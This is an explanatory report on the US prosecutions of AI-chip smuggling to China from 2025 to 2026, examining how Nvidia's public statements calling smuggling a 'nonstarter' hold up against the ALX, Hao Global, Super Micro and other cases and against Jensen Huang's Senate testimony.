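# Nvidia's response to the August 2025 ALX Solutions chip-smuggling charges

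## The charges against ALX Solutions and their outcome

In August 2025 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals living in California, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, with exporting artificial-intelligence chips to China without a licence. The two worked through ALX Solutions, a small company in El Monte, east of Los Angeles. The best-known chip in the case is the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that Nvidia launched in 2022. GPUs do many calculations at once. Engineers first built them to draw images and now use them to train and run most AI models.

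Prosecutors did not accuse Nvidia, but the company responded publicly to the charges, calling smuggling a "nonstarter". How accurate that description is depends partly on who sold the chips in this case, what the buyers told the seller and how the chips left the country.

### Why the chips needed a licence

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces American export rules. In October 2022 it greatly widened the licensing requirements for AI chips going to China and to companies headquartered there, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. US officials justified this by arguing that China was using advanced chips, and supercomputers built with them, to modernise its armed forces and design weapons. For years BIS reviewed licence applications for such chips with a presumption of denial,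 so an honest applicant could expect a refusal.

Whether a product needs a licence depends on its technical classification, its destination, who will use it and for what purpose. An exporter could therefore send an H100 to an ordinary buyer in Singapore or Japan without the licence that the same chip would need for Shenzhen. Smugglers exploit this difference by declaring a permitted destination and then sending the goods on, which officials call diversion. The rules also cover re-exports from a third country, but they are harder to enforce there because the goods have already left the United States.

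The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the rules, covers unlicensed exports and conspiracies to make them. BIS can pursue civil violations with fines and the loss of export privileges. The Justice Department handles criminal cases, in which an individual faces up to 20 years in prison. It must prove that the exporter acted wilfully, so a trader who believed that a shipment of H100s would stay in Singapore has not committed the crime, even if that belief was wrong.

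Geng and Yang were first charged by criminal complaint, the usual first step when federal agents want to make an arrest before a grand jury has heard the case. An investigator swears to the facts in an affidavit, and a magistrate judge decides whether they amount to probable cause. The complaint form itself is short. The one that the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) filed against Benlin Yuan, in an unrelated chip case in Texas, contains little more than dates, a county, a list of statutes and a one-line description of the offence, and the facts are in a Commerce Department agent's affidavit. The defence has had no chance to answer at this stage. Prosecutors describe a complaint as a "formal accusation of criminal conduct, not evidence" in the U.S. Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China linked AI tech smuggling network*.

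### What prosecutors alleged

The complaint against Geng is dated 1 August 2025. Prosecutors say that the exports ran from October 2022 to July 2025. According to Morrison Foerster, the defendants formed ALX 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips. PC Gamer's *Alleged 3-person smuggling operation accused of shifting tens of millions* reports that Geng handled the tiny company's finances, Yang held the title of secretary, and a third person, whom the Justice Department did not name, was chief executive.

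The Justice Department did not name the chipmaker when it announced the case, referring only to the "most powerful GPU chip on the market". The names come from press accounts of the court papers. The fullest account is a Reuters report published by The Sun Malaysia as *Two Chinese nationals charged for illegal Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. According to that report, ALX bought more than 200 H100s between August 2023 and July 2024 from Super Micro Computer, a San Jose company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. ALX allegedly told Super Micro that the customers were in Singapore and Japan.

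One invoice from 2023, for $28,453,855, listed a customer in Singapore. US export control officers stationed there could not confirm that the goods had arrived, and they found no such company at the address on the invoice. BIS runs these end-use checks to see whether products are where the paperwork places them. This detail from the affidavit matters for judging how sellers screen their buyers, because a visit to the address was enough to expose the customer. The press account does not say when the officers visited, or whether Super Micro had tried a similar check before it shipped.

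The defendants are also accused of exporting PNY-branded GeForce RTX 4090 cards. The 4090 is an Nvidia graphics card for gamers, sold in ordinary shops, but it is powerful enough that exporting it to China requires a licence. Reuters gave no quantity.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* reports that investigators reviewed export records, business records and company websites and found at least 21 shipments, the last in December 2024, to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. ALX listed freight forwarders as the ultimate consignees, meaning the parties that would receive and keep the chips, even though forwarders arrange transport for other people's goods and have no use for AI processors themselves. Morrison Foerster counts this among the red flags in the complaint.

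None of the companies that were supposedly receiving the goods paid ALX for them. ALX instead received payments from firms in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. That is the only payment amount prosecutors gave in their announcement, and it is small compared with the $28 million invoice, so most of the money trail remains undescribed.

The December 2024 shipment also had a false label. The defendants allegedly classified controlled chips as EAR99, the catch-all category for low-technology goods that mostly need no licence, according to Morrison Foerster's summary of the complaint. A customs officer who saw that code would have had no reason to ask for a licence, and neither the defendants nor ALX had ever applied for one. The department's own sentence about the label is unclear, and reads as though the lie was declaring the GPUs subject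 to federal rules.

In the week before the announcement, agents searched the ALX office and seized both defendants' phones. Prosecutors say the phones contained messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade US law. If the messages read as described, they are the most important evidence in the criminal case because they bear directly on wilfulness. Odd consignees, third-party payments and a wrong export code can all have innocent explanations, but a discussion of how to get around the law is hard to explain away. The department paraphrased the messages in its announcement and did not quote them.

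The announcement and the Reuters report trace the chips to forwarders in Southeast Asia and the money back to China, but neither identifies the company that ended up running the H100s or says whether anyone had trouble keeping them running. The case therefore offers much more evidence about how smugglers buy chips than about what the chips are worth to their recipients.

### How many H100s

The figure of "more than 200" H100s is hard to reconcile with the Singapore invoice. In 2023 an H100 commonly sold for $25,000 to $40,000, so 200 would have cost $5 million to $8 million. That invoice alone was for more than three times the higher sum. If it covered only 200 H100s, each cost about $142,000.

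Super Micro mainly sells complete servers, and a typical H100 server holds eight GPUs. Such a server then cost very roughly $300,000. At that price, the invoice would cover about 95 servers, a plausible share of a total above 200. All of them together would cost about $60 million, consistent with the "tens of millions of dollars" in the government's announcement. If the total does count servers, ALX obtained at least 1,600 GPUs.

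The arithmetic suggests that the unit was servers, but does not prove it. Reuters wrote of "chips". The invoice may have included other equipment, or it may show a price that ALX quoted to a customer, real or invented, rather than the price it paid Super Micro. Until the unit is clear, "more than 200 H100s" is best read as a minimum. The difference matters because 200 GPUs make a modest research cluster, while 1,600 could train a fairly serious model.

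### The plea and the sentence

Authorities arrested Yang on Saturday 2 August 2025, and Geng surrendered the same day. On Monday 4 August, a magistrate judge in Los Angeles released Geng, a lawful permanent US resident, on a $250,000 bond. The judge set a detention hearing for Yang, who prosecutors said had overstayed her visa. Neither entered a plea, and the court scheduled their arraignment for 11 September.

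The outcome is less certain than the charges. Clough (2026), in *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*, reported for the legal news service Law360 that a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in Los Angeles federal court on 16 January 2026. The plea was to conspiring to unlawfully export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" to China. On 12 June a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for the same kind of conspiracy, according to Clough (2026) in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*. Clough cited the US Attorney's office for the Central District of California, which brought the ALX case.

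Clough's summaries of the two hearings name neither the defendant nor ALX, so the connection is an inference. It is a fairly strong one, because the court, the nationality, the offence and even the phrase about the value all match. The two other chip-smuggling prosecutions that Morrison Foerster describes alongside ALX were in Texas and Florida, but its survey covers only selected cases, and another Los Angeles case could in principle fit the same description.

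Even if this is the ALX case, it has not been confirmed which defendant pleaded guilty. Geng and Yang are both Chinese nationals who lived in Southern California, and the description might also fit the unnamed chief executive. It is also unconfirmed that the person sentenced in June is the one who pleaded guilty in January, although five months is an ordinary interval between plea and sentencing. The other defendant's outcome is unconfirmed too. The available information does not establish that Geng and Yang were both convicted, or that either of them in particular went to prison.

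A year and a day is a light sentence against a statutory maximum of 20 years. The extra day usually means an earlier release than a flat twelve months would, because federal prisoners can earn time off for good conduct only on terms longer than one year. Maximum terms are a poor guide to what federal judges impose, and cooperation with prosecutors or a minor role can shorten a sentence considerably. Without the judge's reasons, we can't tell which of these applied here. If the sentence does belong to this case, it might not do much to deter smugglers who see an invoice for $28 million.

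On 13 January 2026, three days before the plea, BIS dropped the presumption of denial for some earlier-generation AI chips and began to consider exports to China case by case, on conditions that include independent testing in the United States. Exporters still needed a licence, and the change did not help people who had shipped without one. Morrison Foerster expected enforcement to stay as strict as before.

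The plea also does not prove everything in the affidavit. A defendant who pleads guilty to conspiracy admits only the elements of that offence and any facts set out in the plea agreement. The public record therefore shows that someone who closely matches the ALX defendants has admitted to conspiring to export AI chips to China unlawfully. The number of H100s, the false customers in Singapore and Japan, the 21 shipments and the phone messages remain the government's account. That account is detailed and rests largely on records that a court could check.

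Prosecutors allege that ALX gave false destinations to the seller, Super Micro, which they did not charge in the complaint. Nvidia designed the chips, and nothing in the public allegations suggests that it dealt with ALX directly.

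## What Nvidia said about this case and about smuggling in general

Nvidia at first declined to comment on the ALX case, according to an early Reuters report on the arrests. By its second update, on 5 August 2025, Freifeld's Reuters story, *Two Chinese nationals in California accused of illegally shipping Nvidia AI chips*, included statements from an Nvidia spokesperson and Super Micro.

Reuters printed only parts of Nvidia's statement. A fuller version is in bdtechtube's *Two arrested for smuggling AI chips to China* (2025), a repost of a TechCrunch article. Nvidia said the case "demonstrates that smuggling is a nonstarter". It said that it sells mostly to "well-known partners, including OEMs", who help it make sure that all sales follow US export rules, and that even fairly small exporters and shipments face a thorough review. It added that any diverted products would have "no service,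 support or updates", which Technology Magazine's *Arrests Made as Millions of Nvidia Chips Smuggled into China* also quotes.

An OEM (original equipment manufacturer) here means a server builder such as Super Micro. Reuters cut the words "including OEMs" from its quotation, although they are the most relevant to how ALX got its chips.

### The statement clause by clause

According to the government, ALX's plan worked for nearly three years, so it was not a nonstarter. The arrests support the more modest claim that smugglers run a real risk of prison. They also show that chips got out, since prosecutors could not otherwise have charged anyone with exporting them. We can't tell from one prosecution how many other exporters went unnoticed.

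Nvidia's reading of the case has another weakness. Undetected smuggling never produces a case, so if every detected case counts as proof that smuggling fails, no case could count against that claim.

Nvidia worded its sentence about partners carefully. It sells "primarily" to them, they "help" with compliance, and the claim of compliance covers only the sales. ALX, a California company, allegedly bought from Super Micro, another California company, so the unlicensed export came after Super Micro's sale. If Super Micro believed what ALX told it about customers in Singapore and Japan, the sale may have broken no rule. Nvidia's sentence could then be true of every sale its partners make, and many chips could still reach China.

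Nvidia promised scrutiny of small exporters but did not specify who carries it out. It could have meant its own staff, its partners, customs officers or BIS. In the ALX case, US export control officers in Singapore made the check that prosecutors describe and could not find the supposed customer, but the exports allegedly continued until July 2025.

Only the warning about service concerns what happens after a chip has been diverted. It is also the part of the statement that Nvidia controls most directly, because the company decides who gets its engineers' help and many of its software updates. The warning is slightly at odds with the opening line, since Nvidia would not need to withhold support from smuggled chips if no chips were smuggled.

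Nvidia had made part of its argument about service on 24 July 2025, twelve days before the ALX statement, in response to a Financial Times report on the black market for its chips in China. It said that building data centres from smuggled products was a "losing proposition" both technically and economically, because data centres need service and support, which it provides only for authorised products. The phrase does not appear in the ALX statement as quoted by Reuters, TechCrunch or Technology Magazine.

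### The replies from 2024 to 2026

In December 2024 the US Commerce Department asked Nvidia to find out how its chips were reaching China, and Nvidia was pressing Dell and Super Micro to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia, according to TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*. Nvidia told Reuters that it insisted on strict compliance from customers and partners, and that grey-market resale, meaning trade outside a manufacturer's authorised channels, would be a "burden" on its business. It denied profiting from such resales but did not deny that they took place.

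Nvidia's tone was much sharper in May 2025. Anthropic, an American AI company that runs its Claude models partly on Nvidia hardware, had argued for strong export controls and cited smuggling stories. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) recounts two of them. In one, Hong Kong customs officers arrested two people in 2023 over 70 "computer display cards" packed with 617 pounds of lobsters. In the other, a woman tried to enter China with 202 Intel processors under a false pregnant belly. Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive electronics travelling in baby bumps or with live lobsters.

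Read literally, Nvidia's reply is a point about size, though TechSpot treats it as a denial that the incidents happened. The point has some merit, since the processors under the belly were Intel's and a full AI server is too big to hide under a coat. But the reply did not address the methods that matter most. Anthropic's spokesperson told Fortune that the "well-documented issue" was "shell companies, smuggling, and other illegal loopholes". Three months later, prosecutors accused ALX of naming false customers and shipping through freight forwarders, which is much closer to Anthropic's description than to hiding hardware in a lobster crate.

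Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, went further that spring, saying there was no evidence of chips being diverted. He said so again in November 2025, three months after the ALX charges and after an Nvidia spokesperson had said publicly what the case showed.

That same month prosecutors announced another chip-smuggling case, brought in Florida, with arrests that Fortune (2025) places in three states. *Nvidia china smuggling ai chips h200*, techyes' mirror of an article in The Verge, reproduces the longer statement that Nvidia's John Rizzo gave in response. Its central sentence repeats Nvidia's July wording but replaces "losing proposition" with "nonstarter", the word Nvidia used in its ALX response: "Trying to cobble together datacenters from smuggled products is a nonstarter", Rizzo wrote, "both technically and economically". The August statement had mentioned small exporters.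 Rizzo instead mentioned "small sales of older generation products on the secondary market", which he said were also under strict scrutiny.

In August, Nvidia called smuggling in general a nonstarter, but in November it used the term for building data centres out of smuggled parts. The later claim is easier to defend, because a trader can successfully smuggle eight GPUs and sell them to a university laboratory without anyone building a data centre.

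In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported smuggling at that scale. According to DIGITIMES's summary, the alleged scheme supplied the Chinese AI company DeepSeek with thousands of GPUs from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H100's generation. Shell companies in Southeast Asia allegedly bought Nvidia servers and assembled them into complete data centres, which Nvidia's OEM partners inspected and approved. The smugglers then took the servers apart and moved them to China piece by piece, carrying the GPU units in suitcases. If the report is right, the size of a server does little to prevent smuggling, because the valuable parts can be removed.

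Nvidia answered that it had seen no "substantiation" and received no tips about "phantom data centers" built to deceive it and its partners. "While such smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive," a representative added. Gizmodo mocked, somewhat fairly, how specific the denial was. Nvidia denied having heard of one elaborate scheme to build, dismantle and rebuild data centers, but it did not deny that DeepSeek had the chips.

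Several of the 2026 replies were more cautious. After Bloomberg reported that servers with Nvidia chips had reached the Chinese technology company Alibaba through Thailand, a spokesperson said only that Nvidia expected strict compliance from its partners "at every level" and would keep working with the government, according to Wccftech. But in July 2026 Nvidia reused the ALX wording almost unchanged, adding "on both sides of the globe", according to *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating Supermicro smuggling scandal* (Martindale, 2026). Nvidia had written that wording about a tiny exporter that allegedly lied to its supplier, whereas the July scandal involved people at Super Micro itself and an Nvidia employee.

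### Huang's change of position

Huang abandoned the denial in December 2026, shortly after returning to his job. He had resigned in November, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). He has been president, chief executive and a board member again since 23 November. When NVIDIA announced his return, it disclosed that independent directors were still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. It had also set up a board committee on national security and export control.

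Much of the concern was about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Huang previously had a personal relationship with one of its former executives, whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He denies that he gave her confidential information or believed she was a spy.

On 1 December members of the House of Representatives questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. Representative Gregory Meeks said afterwards that Huang "now agrees that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China", TechSpot reports. Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in public that, "regretfully", he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). He described a long supply chain from Nvidia to computer makers, data centres and cloud companies,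 with "sources of leakages" along the way. Nvidia's statement on the ALX case had presented the computer makers in that chain as the safeguard against smuggling.

Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Jensen Huang of lying about the lack of evidence. He replied, "It was not a lie," and added, "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This defence covers only one customer. It doesn't explain how he could say in November 2025 that there was no evidence, when federal prosecutors had already charged people with sending Nvidia chips to China and Nvidia had commented on the charges.

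Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspections of its data centres. Mollman reports that Huang told the senators Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine some of the boxes there. Nvidia therefore already had grounds for suspicion two months before it called smuggling a nonstarter, and five months before Huang repeated that there was no evidence. Megaspeed's reluctance doesn't prove diversion, though, and Huang may have sincerely believed what he said.

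### Which of the replies fit together

Over these two years Nvidia and Huang made four different claims about smuggling, often several at once.

| Claim | When Nvidia or Huang made it |
|---|---|
| There is no evidence that it happens | Spring 2025, November 2025 |
| It is impractical | May 2025 ("tall tales"), August 2025 ("nonstarter"), November 2025, December 2025 ("far-fetched"), July 2026 |
| It does not pay | December 2024 (for Nvidia); July, August and November 2025 and July 2026 (for the buyer) |
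| Nvidia complies and follows up on tips | December 2024, August 2025, December 2025, throughout 2026 |

Nvidia's claim about compliance is consistent with its other three claims, and also with smuggling on an enormous scale, since a company can follow every rule and pursue every tip while other people move its products across borders. That makes it the safest thing for Nvidia to say. It is also the only one of the four claims that Huang's December testimony did not weaken.

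The claims that smuggling is impractical and that it is not worthwhile are also compatible. But both are predictions about how buyers and traders will behave, so a trade that continues year after year is evidence against both. Buyers may misjudge one purchase, but they are less likely to keep paying for chips they can't use.

Huang's claim that there was no evidence of chip diversion contradicts Nvidia's statement on the ALX case. Nvidia can't use the case to show anything about smuggling unless it accepts that the case involved smuggling. Huang could have meant that Nvidia itself had no proof, or that there was no evidence of diversion by large direct customers, but he did not say so in his reply to Warren.

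"Nonstarter" is also hard to reconcile with what Huang now says. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that the problem is so complex that industry and government must address it together. He also believes that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them or would divert them. That claim is about what Nvidia believed when it sold the chips, so it can be true even if many of them ended up in China.

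### Whose interests the replies serve

Critics see the replies as part of a lobbying effort. If chips are hardly ever smuggled, and are nearly worthless when they are, Congress has little reason to make Nvidia track its products or vet its customers more closely. The timing gives this view some support. In the same week as the ALX statement, Nvidia published an argument against "kill switches", mechanisms for disabling a chip remotely. Congress was then considering a bipartisan bill to require location checks, though not kill switches, in export-controlled chips (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Nvidia's dispute with Anthropic was also about export policy from the start, and Nvidia accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI".

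Warren told the December hearing that Huang had "lobbied hard to kill" provisions against the trade in the previous year's defence bill, and had won. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), by the hardware-review outlet GamersNexus, includes interviews with middlemen and concludes that Nvidia was "playing all sides".

Nvidia's motive gives readers a reason to want evidence from other sources, but it does not make Nvidia's claims false. Its main objection to kill switches was that hackers could exploit them, and the strength of that argument does not depend on how many chips reach China. Anthropic also had an interest in the matter. TechSpot suggests that it wanted Nvidia's GPUs kept in the United States to secure its own supply and limit competition.

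Nvidia maintains that diversion causes it problems and brings no benefit. This is largely right for resold chips, since Nvidia earns nothing when one owner sells to another, and the resale may replace a new purchase. But the H100s in the ALX case allegedly came through Super Micro, so Nvidia would have been paid for them regardless of where they went next. When Nvidia could sell every chip it had, a smuggler's order would only have displaced another customer's, but at other times it would have added revenue.

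Nvidia has to weigh any such revenue against the legal risk and the political damage, which by the end of 2026 included investigations in both houses of Congress. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, said after the closed session that Huang had dropped his argument that smuggling was "fake news" and softened his stance on anti-smuggling legislation.

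## The claim that sales through known partners prevent smuggling

After the ALX arrests, Nvidia told reporters that it sells mainly to well-known partners who help it comply with export rules. Whether this keeps chips out of China depends on how much the partners know about where the chips go. In most sales, they know little beyond who their own customer is, and smuggling usually happens later in the supply chain.

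### From Nvidia to the end user

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia wants a few hundred H100s. Nvidia sells the GPUs to an OEM, and Nvidia's export-control staff review the sale. Huang told the Senate in writing that this team evaluates potential sales, researches buyers and looks for red flags. But the buyer at this stage is often a large manufacturer that Nvidia has dealt with for years, so there are few red flags to find.

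The OEM builds the GPUs into servers and sells them to the data centre or to a reseller. The OEM's compliance staff ask who will operate the machines, keep the customer's written answer and sometimes visit the site after delivery. A reseller should ask its own customer the same questions, but it is often a smaller company with fewer staff to do so. The end user may rent the servers to tenants that neither Nvidia nor the OEM has dealt with.

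BIS can visit the declared address, as its officers did in Singapore in the ALX case, but it can check only a small share of shipments. Customs officers mostly see what the exporter wrote on the form. The more times a chip is resold, the more Nvidia and the government rely on what each buyer said about the next.

At the December 2026 hearing, Huang argued that he could not be held accountable for which companies his customers sold to, according to McGuire (2026) in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He may be right legally, but this leaves the screening to OEMs and resellers, who have the same trouble knowing whom their customers sell to.

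### What the law expects a seller to know

A company that ships a controlled chip to China without a licence can face a civil penalty regardless of what it believed. If a company lawfully sold the chip to someone who then diverted it, its liability usually depends on what it knew. The rules forbid causing, aiding or abetting a violation. They define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by deliberately not asking.

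BIS publishes a list of "red flags" to help sellers judge this, such as a product that doesn't fit the buyer's line of business or a freight forwarder named as the final destination. Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the guidance in a letter to Nvidia, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. A seller that goes ahead despite red flags that "cannot be explained or justified" risks BIS concluding that it had knowledge. BIS can also treat deliberately ignoring red flags as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case.

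The guidance has traditionally not generally required exporters to verify what a customer tells them unless there is a red flag. This helps smugglers who look like ordinary customers. Super Micro, for example, may never have seen the export papers on which ALX allegedly named freight forwarders.

The standard also applies to particular transactions. Huang testified that he probably became aware around 2025 that some Nvidia chips were possibly being smuggled. Knowing that smuggling happens is different from knowing that a given order will end up in China, but it makes accepting a strange order harder to excuse.

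Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the hearings, is the most direct test of Nvidia's own screening. Drawing on New York Times reporting, McGuire writes that it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a holding company owned by its then executive Alice Huang transferred it to a newly formed Singapore entity. Three weeks before the transfer, the Commerce Department had blocked sales of AI chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Megaspeed had no customers or experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, with outside financing and a large commitment from Alibaba.

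Young AI cloud companies often buy GPUs with borrowed money, so thin accounts alone prove little. But a seller should clear up thin accounts and the timing of the ownership change before shipping when the two appear together. McGuire thinks the hearings pointed to "a massive compliance failure" at Nvidia even if nobody there knew of any diversion.

According to McGuire, Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia cut it off in June 2025. If so, Nvidia made the right decision but its customers did not follow it, which is a serious problem for a system that relies on partners.

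### The cases since ALX

Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s over about seven months. The H200 is a later version of the H100 with more memory. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the scheme. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

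Prosecutors charged two other men in connection with the scheme, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. The complaint against Gong alleges that conspirators bought GPUs through straw purchasers, who buy for a hidden customer, and that these purchasers claimed the chips were for US customers or for countries where exports needed no licence. The claim about US customers is a particular problem for Nvidia's argument, because a sale inside the United States needs no export licence, and a partner who believed the buyer would have seen no export to screen.

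Nvidia had responded to the Florida case with its assurance about small secondary-market sales. The alleged buyer in that case was Janford Realtor, a property company that had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). An order for AI processors from a property company is close to a textbook warning sign.

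The largest case concerns Super Micro, the OEM that supplied ALX. On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang of the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker and contractor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. An unnamed company in Southeast Asia ordered servers and posed as their end user. Super Micro shipped the servers, often through Taiwan, to that company, which sent them on to China.

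The Southeast Asian company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, a figure that press reports often give as the value of the diverted servers. The department gave a value for diverted servers only for the few weeks from late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China. The announcement does not include a total, which could be much closer to $2.5 billion.

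In August 2025, the same month as Nvidia's ALX statement, Super Micro's compliance team audited the servers and recorded 2,107 of them, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors say the defendants had set out non-working replicas and that the real machines had already gone to China. The defendants allegedly prepared the same deception for a Commerce Department inspection that December.

If the indictment is accurate, a known partner had a compliance team, sent it to look at the goods and still lost track of them. The alleged deception also came partly from inside the company, where Liaw was head of business development and sat on the board. It's much harder for a compliance department to refuse a founder who wants the sale than a suspicious stranger.

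Super Micro says that it is not a defendant and that the case has not affected its operations. It has also ended its contract with Sun and cut ties with the other two, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. The indictment partly supports the company by describing its compliance team as a target of the deception. Nvidia still listed Super Micro in its partner network that June, according to Warren's letter.

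Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026. He has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask, and the court will sentence him in September 2027. (EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, but Reuters had reported the plea a month earlier.) Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large.

A separate Taiwanese investigation reached Nvidia in July 2026, when authorities searched the home and workplace of an Nvidia employee surnamed Chang, a different man from the Super Micro manager, and detained him on suspicion of falsifying business documents. Selling restricted GPUs to China is not strictly a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors rely on fraud and forgery laws, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*. The suspects also included people who worked for a Super Micro distributor and a data-centre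 operator, so investigators had found suspects at every stage of the chain, from the chip designer to the data centre.

In August 2026 the Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people, alleging that 74 of 130 servers built around Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip, entered China. It is unconfirmed whether the Nvidia employee is among the nine.

Nobody has accused Nvidia as a company. It repeated its "nonstarter" statement but, more usefully, also drew up a whitelist of approved buyers that month and, at the White House's urging, sent staff to inspect customers' data centres. Both steps suggest that Nvidia no longer thought it could leave the checking to its partners.

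On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owned a technology company in the San Gabriel Valley, the same part of greater Los Angeles as ALX. He faces a three-count indictment for allegedly using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). He has not been convicted.

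The best evidence for Nvidia's claim may come from a related case. *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a company called Topmost, which reportedly has links to a California businessman recently indicted for smuggling GPUs. The report does not name him, but the description fits Lui. Topmost's website calls it an authorised reseller for 2CRSi, which makes servers with Nvidia GPUs. In October 2CRSi disclosed a grand jury subpoena about a client that "we ourselves had reported to the authorities". If that client was Topmost, a partner noticed something wrong and acted on it, as Nvidia says partners do, though it would still matter how many servers had already shipped.

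### Chinese-owned buyers in the United States

Some of the chips that worry Congress reach Chinese companies without smuggling. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that two of Nvidia's American customers have Chinese owners. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit, did the analysis for CBS.

One of the two is RiCloud AI in San Jose, which belongs to a company in Shenzhen. Deutscher reports that RiCloud is an Nvidia "preferred partner", which gives it access to high-end GPUs, software and technical support. It recently agreed to lease $120 million worth of servers to a Taiwanese whisky company that made $609,000 in profit last year. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *CBS* (2026) notes that US authorities have not accused RiCloud or its parent of any violation.

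The other is Aivres, a server maker that has exported about $3 billion worth of Nvidia-powered computers to Southeast Asia since 2024. Deutscher calls it a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company on the US Entity List, which restricts trade with the companies it names. But an analyst quoted by Asia Times says Aivres is no longer a subsidiary of Inspur's listed company, and Aivres itself is not on the Entity List. Its customers included Megaspeed.

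US rules allowed Chinese-owned companies to buy the chips inside the United States, and renting them out abroad could be legal too. Tom's Hardware describes one such rental arrangement, which the Wall Street Journal uncovered and lawyers considered lawful. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, Aivres supplied an Indonesian company, and a Shanghai startup called INF Tech rented about 2,300 of the GPUs in Jakarta.

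None of this should count as smuggling, and critics who add it to the smuggling total overstate their case. But it does weaken Nvidia's assurance about "well-known partners", because a partner Nvidia knows well can still have a Chinese owner or serve mainly Chinese users. CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Chinese government partly owns one of Nvidia's "core strategic partners" in Southeast Asia.

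### How much goes unnoticed

The ALX, Hao Global, Super Micro and Lui cases involve roughly $1 billion in diverted or intercepted goods, counting only the $510 million for Super Micro. Nvidia's revenue over the same years was hundreds of billions of dollars. The $1 billion includes only the smuggling that investigators found and chose to prosecute, so the comparison doesn't show that partners stop nearly all smuggling.

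Other estimates are higher. The Financial Times report that prompted Nvidia's "losing proposition" remark put the value at $1 billion for about three months of 2025. Culper Research, a short-seller that profits if Nvidia's shares fall, claims that China accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year. Warren cites this figure, but it combines illegal diversion with sales to Southeast Asian intermediaries, some of which may have been lawful.

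Prosecutions also come late. ALX's alleged exports began in 2022, nearly three years before the arrests, so some smuggling in 2026 may not reach court until 2029. A rise in cases could mean more smuggling or more investigators. Some cases fail for reasons unrelated to whether the chips reached China, and a judge excluded key evidence in one of the five cases EconoTimes reviewed.

The court record is unfair to Nvidia in that it mostly leaves out its partners' successes. When an OEM turns away a suspicious buyer, there is usually no crime to charge and no press release. Nvidia could partly correct this by publishing how many orders it and its partners refuse each year, and why.

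McGuire argues that investigators should instead work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centres. Comparing those records with the chips on site would give a real estimate of smuggling. Senators pressed Huang for the number of chips that went to Megaspeed alone, and he did not provide it.

### The argument against self-policing

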